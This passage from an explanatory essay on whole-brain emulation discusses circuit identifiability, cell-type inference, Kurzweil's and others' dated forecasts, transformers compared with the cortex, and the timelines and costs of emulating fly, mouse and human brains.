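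This problem may persist in mammals. Technicians can image preserved tissue for years, but a brain has to stay alive and healthy during a recording. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of large brains to become feasible long before anyone can record every neuron in one. Modellers would then have to infer how most neurons behave from their shape, connections and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

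### Different parameters, same activity

Even good recordings may not determine a model's parameters, because different circuits can produce the same activity. Suppose that neuron A excites neuron C and neuron B inhibits it, so that

C's firing rate = a × A's rate − b × B's rate

Suppose also that in normal life B always fires half as fast as A. The table compares two circuits with different connection strengths when A fires 10 times a second.

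| Circuit | a | b | C's rate with B firing 5 times a second | C's rate with B silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| Two | 4 | 4 | 20 | 40 |

With B working normally, C fires twice as fast as A in both circuits, so no amount of passive recording could distinguish them. An experimenter could tell them apart by silencing B. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues want more experiments that disturb neurons, as Randi's did. A copy with the wrong connection strengths might behave correctly until a drug, an injury or an unfamiliar situation changed how B responds to A.

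In 2004 Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated a crustacean stomach circuit and found that many different versions of it produced lifelike rhythms. All the versions had the same three kinds of cell and the same possible connections, so a diagram of the circuit would not have been enough to identify which version a given animal had. Living animals vary in a similar way. In 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder measured the same identified neurons in different crabs and found that some ion-channel currents were two to four times as large in some animals as in others.

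Behaviour is an even weaker guide to what happens inside a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up.

In work published in 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar tested how much a connectome constrains a network's activity. They built an artificial "teacher" network and a "student" network with the same connections but different properties for its individual neurons, then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity. The shared wiring often did little to make the rest of the student's activity match, but adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could be enough to do so. This suggests that someone with the complete wiring of a large brain might be able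 to copy it using recordings from only some of its neurons. However, the researchers already knew the equations of their networks, which is not the case for a brain.

Knowing what a circuit does can also fill gaps. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Turaga and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system, with tens of thousands of neurons of 64 types. They took the wiring from the connectome and trained the remaining parameters so that the network could detect motion in videos. The model's neurons then behaved much like real neurons recorded in 26 earlier studies. Eon used this model for its fly's vision.

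This success complicates the case for copying. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to copy a brain without knowing what each circuit is for, but Lappalainen and colleagues made up for missing measurements by using the knowledge that their circuit detects motion. That method is much harder to apply to a piece of human frontal cortex, because nobody could specify the task it performs.

### Where repetition still helps

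The visual model needed only 734 adjustable parameters because its builders assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties. They also repeated one circuit across the fly's visual field. The Carboncopies Foundation points out that this circuit is a template based on many samples, so the model doesn't represent any particular fly's visual system. Even researchers who start from a scan have therefore relied on repetition where measurements were missing.

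They need less repetition than Kurzweil does. His plan requires whole circuits to be alike, whereas someone copying a brain can keep every neuron's own connections and assume only that neurons of one type respond to input in the same way. If that is true, a laboratory could measure a few cells of each type and use the results for the rest. The saving grows with the size of the brain:

| Animal | Neurons | Types | Neurons per type |
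|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 118 | about 3 |
| Fly (brain) | 139,000 | about 8,400 | about 17 |
| Mouse (brain) | 71 million | about 5,300 | about 13,000 |

The mouse cell types are defined by gene activity and include some cells that aren't neurons, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, measuring several cells of each type looks much more practical than recording from 71 million neurons.

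The fly results give this approach some support, since the model by Shiu and colleagues did well with every neuron following the same rules. Its failure with Usnea suggests that the model would do better with separate rules for each type of neuron. But the worm's wiring diagram is a reason for caution because, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, earlier researchers completed it by assuming, without good reason, that some neurons they had traced were representative of others.

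Averaging measurements from different animals can also produce a model that doesn't work. Suppose a neuron works properly only if the strength of its input multiplied by its excitability is 12. One animal's neuron has values of 2 and 6, and another's has 6 and 2. Both work, but a neuron with the average values, 4 and 4, doesn't, because their product is 16. In 2002, Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues averaged the parameters of model neurons that behaved alike and got a neuron that behaved differently. Modellers can reduce this risk by copying complete sets of values from individual cells, if someone has measured all the values in the same cell.

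A neuron's type also doesn't reveal what an individual has learned, much of which probably lies in the strengths of particular synapses. Those strengths would have to come from the scan. In 2021 Simone Holler, Gregor Schuhknecht and colleagues recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were stronger. If this relationship holds reliably across the brain, a scan would capture much of what the person had learned, and researchers could infer many of the remaining properties from cell types.

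Zanichelli and colleagues propose to work out such rules in worms, larval zebrafish and flies by collecting recordings, wiring and chemical data from the same animals. Researchers could then hide part of the data, fill it in by type and test whether the model still predicts the animal's neural activity. They could also scan two animals with different training and check whether each model shows what its own animal learned, which a standard circuit could not do.

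## Whether brain simulation is a likely route to human-level machine intelligence

Even if researchers can copy a brain, engineers may build a machine with human abilities some other way first. Kurzweil expected brain research to be the main route. In his replies to critics, excerpted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, he called it "an effective game plan" to find the brain's principles of operation and run them on a powerful enough computer. Kurzweil (2000) also considered copying, and said that if engineers scanned his brain and recreated it in a computer in 2035, the result would "act as if he were Ray Kurzweil" once they had dealt with its early faults.

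### The dated predictions

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | open, and no longer unusual |
| Kurzweil: a copy of his brain would behave like him | 2000 | 2035 | open, but nobody has copied even a mouse's brain |
| Kurzweil: people merge with far more capable machines (the Singularity) | 2005 | about 2045 | open |
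| Markram: a human brain "in 10 years" | 2009 | 2019 | failed |
| Modha: a human-sized simulation close to real time | 2009 | 2019 | size reached in 2012, speed still far short in 2024 |
| Kurzweil: researchers understand the brain's "basic principles of operation" | 2010 | 2030 | open, and hard to score |

Kurzweil never said what would count as a basic principle. By a generous standard, the cerebellum might already qualify, because researchers have known its main circuit for decades. But they still disagree about its learning rule, and nobody knows whether the cortex performs one computation or many, so four more years look too few to meet a strict standard.

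The Turing test is easier to assess. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029, under rules that Kurzweil calls much harder than other versions. Those rules require two-hour interviews, so the five-minute result doesn't decide the bet.

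Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level machine intelligence has become more conventional. In 2018 a survey of AI experts pointed to about 2060. Kurzweil reports that by May 2022 the consensus on Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, matched his date, and later moved to as early as 2026. In July 2026 Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding standard.

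Carl Zimmer, who attended a conference on the Singularity and then visited researchers in related fields, wrote in Scientific American that nobody would gain "cybernetic immortality" in the next few decades. In *Reconstructing a brain* (2015), Myers welcomed the work of Jeff Lichtman's laboratory on reconstructing brain tissue but thought it had a very long way to go. Both critics have been right so far, but their doubts were about copying people, and Kurzweil's forecast for machine intelligence could come true by another route.

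### The machines that came first

The systems that led forecasters to expect human-level machine intelligence sooner were built without simulating brain regions or measuring cortical circuits. A language model begins as an artificial network with random connection strengths. A training program shows it text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, engineers train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems with checkable solutions.

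By the autumn of 2026, such systems could do some work that few people can. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Whether these systems match people's general abilities is still disputed. The ARC Prize Foundation tests machines in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported that Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with extra software features that OpenAI had designed, but said it was not claiming that Astra has general intelligence. Gary Marcus denies that Astra has general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*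 (June 2026) that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, if it arrives this century. The institute's definition of AGI requires a machine to outperform leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

### Kurzweil's 2024 explanation

Kurzweil describes the breakthrough as a victory for connectionism, which uses networks of simple units, over symbolic programs, which follow rules that people write. His objection to written rules is that they interact. A program with n rules has

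2ⁿ − 1

combinations of rules that might produce a mistake. Ten rules have 1,023 combinations, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Even if very few combinations cause trouble, programmers eventually reach a point where each rule they add to fix one error creates several others. A network avoids this because training finds the patterns.

Kurzweil recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964. Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a single-layer network, recognised printed letters but often failed when their size or font changed. He told Kurzweil that feeding its output into more layers of the same kind should help, but he died in 1971 without testing the idea. In Kurzweil's account, large networks of many layers were impractical until hardware improved. Between 1969 and 2016, the computing power that a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 2.8 billion.

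Brain research plays a smaller part in this history than in the game plan. The history also complicates another forecast, Kurzweil's (2013) undated prediction of an artificial neocortex with the "full range and flexibility" of the human one. He could say that today's networks are on the way to it, but if any machine with the right abilities counts as an artificial neocortex, the forecast is no longer about how brains work.

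### The transformer as a repeated module

*The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, The New Republic's review of the 2024 book, is only a qualified endorsement of Kurzweil's views, as its title indicates. Whether the success of trained networks supports him depends on which of his claims is meant.

The best case for him is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, x, and passes the lists through a stack of blocks that share one design. In simplified form, each block updates every list twice:

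x(new) = x + attention(x, earlier words)

x(next) = x(new) + network(x(new))

The attention step adds information from whichever earlier words seem relevant, and a small network then processes the result. The adjustable numbers in each block start out random, and training sets them. GPT-3, with its 96 blocks, uses lists of 12,288 numbers, and each block has about 12 × 12,288² adjustable numbers, or 1.8 billion:

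96 × 1.8 billion ≈ 174 billion

That is nearly all of the model's 175 billion trained parameters. A programmer can write the design in a few hundred lines of code, but the parameters take up 350 billion bytes, at two bytes each.

This closely resembles Kurzweil's account of the brain as the product of a short design, random variation and training. Such a system can acquire varied and sophisticated abilities.

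The success of transformers says much less about whether the cortex is such a system. By Bayes's rule, evidence changes the odds of a claim according to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true:

new odds = old odds × P(transformers succeed, if the cortex repeats one circuit) ÷ P(transformers succeed, if it does not)

Engineers did not copy transformers from the cortex, so the probability that transformers would succeed should be similar whether or not the cortex is uniform. If someone thinks a uniform cortex is as likely as not, and puts the probability of that success at 60% with a uniform cortex and 50% without one, the success of transformers raises the odds of a uniform cortex from 1 to 1.2, and its probability from 50% to only about 55%.

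Transformers also differ from the cortex in ways that could matter. Attention lets a word draw directly on any earlier word in the model's input, whereas most cortical neurons connect mainly to others nearby. Zador's point about the number of examples also applies to transformers. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion words and pieces of words, while a child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens.

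The opposing view is that artificial networks make brain simulation unnecessary and reveal nothing about brains. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the summary of a report from a project he led, likewise calls modern AI designs fundamentally different from brains. Stanford University's *Course Notes* take a position in between. They say that artificial networks have done little for the scientific understanding of brains, but that the two largely agree at one level of abstraction, and that this agreement was important to the networks' success.

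Artificial networks can reveal something about brains. For example, after training, the units of a network built with the fly's visual wiring behaved like the fly's real neurons. But brain simulation has so far been unnecessary for building capable machines. Kurzweil was largely right that a design based on a repeated, trainable circuit can achieve a great deal, but he wrongly expected that engineers would have to find that circuit in the brain.

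### What brain research can still contribute

Engineers have borrowed from neuroscience before. The layered design of networks for recognising images came partly from Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex. In 2015 DeepMind described a program that learned Atari games by replaying stored experiences. Its designers connected this idea with the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. The design of the transformer draws much less on biology.

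*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes two possible routes to machines more intelligent than people. Programmers could develop intelligent algorithms by hand or replicate a human brain in great detail. Today's neural networks fit neither description, because people write the training procedure but not the algorithm it produces.

Bostrom also argued that researchers working towards emulation could learn enough about the brain to build brain-inspired AI before they had a working copy of it. A rough idea of how neurons learn might improve a machine, whereas an emulation needs all its important parts to work together. So even if brain research had led the field, emulation would probably not have produced the first human-level machine.

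Brain emulation has attracted less money than AI, despite having the clear goal that appealed to Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that the world spent about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past 20 years, and that everyone who works specifically on brain emulation could fit in one workshop room. Kurzweil cites corporate investment in AI of $189 billion in 2022 alone, nearly 400 times that annual figure. AI companies are no longer waiting for a discovery about how children learn so much from so few examples, though one could still be valuable to them.

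### When an emulation might arrive

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated dates by generating 100,000 random scenarios. In each one, a human emulation arrives when the last of its requirements is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

To find the hardware date, the program picks a level of detail, usually near the one that tracks the voltages in each piece of a neuron, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then finds the year in which that budget buys enough computing power. Serious work on scanning starts at a random time within 30 years and takes ten years, give or take ten. Work on turning a scan into a running model starts at the same time, but its duration varies much more. If the hardware were ready in 2048, the scanning in 2042 and the modelling in 2055, emulation would arrive in 2055.

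Sandberg ran the model with two sets of data on the price of computing.

| Result | Newer data | Older data |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of arrival by (if it ever arrives) | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrival dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Chance before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Scenarios where computers never become good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Hardware is the last requirement | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning is last | 8% | 17% |
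| Neuroscience is last | 35% | 51% |

Counting the scenarios that fail, the chance of an emulation is 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2064 with the newer data and about 25% by 2059 with the older data. Sandberg warns readers not to take the failure rates seriously as probabilities, and admits that the model mostly combines his own guesses. The model also assumes that emulation is possible in principle.

The model's emphasis on hardware now looks dated, since the State of Brain Emulation report identifies experimental data as the main barrier. If hardware were the last obstacle, emulations of small animals would give years of warning. But Sandberg points out that a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after the field had seemed stuck for a long time. By then, computers might be cheap enough to run a great many copies of an emulation at once.

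Forecasters' estimates are not much more optimistic than the model's. In October 2025, the estimate from 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. The same page showed a 1% estimate for a related question, whether emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence.

### What it would cost

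Schons is more hopeful about dates, and offers these figures as optimistic estimates for the first convincing emulation at each scale.

| Brain | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Under a million neurons (fruit fly, young zebrafish) | 3 to 8 years from 2026 | about $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars |

The mouse and human figures assume that the small brain succeeds first. Schons says costs could easily be ten times higher, and a mouse could take ten years longer and a human 20 to 50 years longer. With those delays, a human emulation would arrive between the late 2060s and the late 2090s, a range that includes the Metaculus estimate. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so even on his schedule there would be no emulation of Kurzweil's own brain in 2035.

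The case for optimism is that the cost of mapping a brain is falling fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to proofread the computer's tracing of the neurons would add $7–21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that cuts this proofreading about 80-fold. Schons puts proofreading at about $1,000 for each rodent neuron. An 80-fold cut would reduce that to $12.50, close to the $10 at which mapping the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost about $1 billion.

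Mapping a human brain on the same budget would require a price of one cent per neuron, a thousand times lower. Schons scales up current costs and estimates that the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion. He allows only tens of billions for a complete emulation, so that estimate depends on mapping becoming much cheaper still.

Recording living brains is a harder problem. Today's best optical methods can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that a mouse brain requires 14 billion measurements a second and a human brain 17.2 trillion. According to the report's summary, researchers' ability to gather data has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, reaching the mouse figure would take about 40 years and the human figure about 85. Schons's dates for larger brains therefore depend on inferring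 activity from structure and chemistry, and the late 2040s will be too early if that method fails.

### Whether AI could speed it up

Some people expect advanced AI to make brain emulation happen much sooner. In *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, a message to an internet discussion group, Clark (2025) relays a forecast that brain uploading will become an emerging technology in April 2028 and an existing one that October. By contrast, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* was 1.5% in December 2024, though the 49 forecasters disagreed widely.

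PATHFINDER shows that AI can already do a large part of the proofreading, but this might not save much time because imaging is also slow. Wellcome estimated that the whole mouse project would take up to 17 years, including about five years of imaging on 20 electron microscopes. If AI did all the proofreading instantly and for free, the cost would fall by more than 95%, but the project would still take at least five years unless it bought more microscopes. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so imaging one in five years with the same equipment would take 60,000 microscopes. Expansion microscopy should reduce this number.

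Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across the whole process. Much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry limits its speed. Laboratories also rely on practical skills that take years to learn, and a model may turn out to need hundreds of kinds of molecular measurement. A very capable AI could design better experiments and might work out how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. But it would still need recordings from living animals to check those predictions, and small brains would have to be copied successfully before anyone risked copying a human one.

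This matters to people who hope emulation will make advanced AI safer. Schons began studying it partly for that reason, because he thought AI systems might share human values if engineers could transfer thought and behaviour to them from human brains. He is less sure now because AI is developing so quickly. If human-level AI comes first, an emulation would also have to compete with it. Schons estimates that even a simple simulation of a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics processors, and Metaculus forecasters expect the first emulation to cost about $7,600 for each hour it experiences. At that price, few people would use one to write software or do research that a trained network could do, and the main customers would be people who want to study or preserve a brain.
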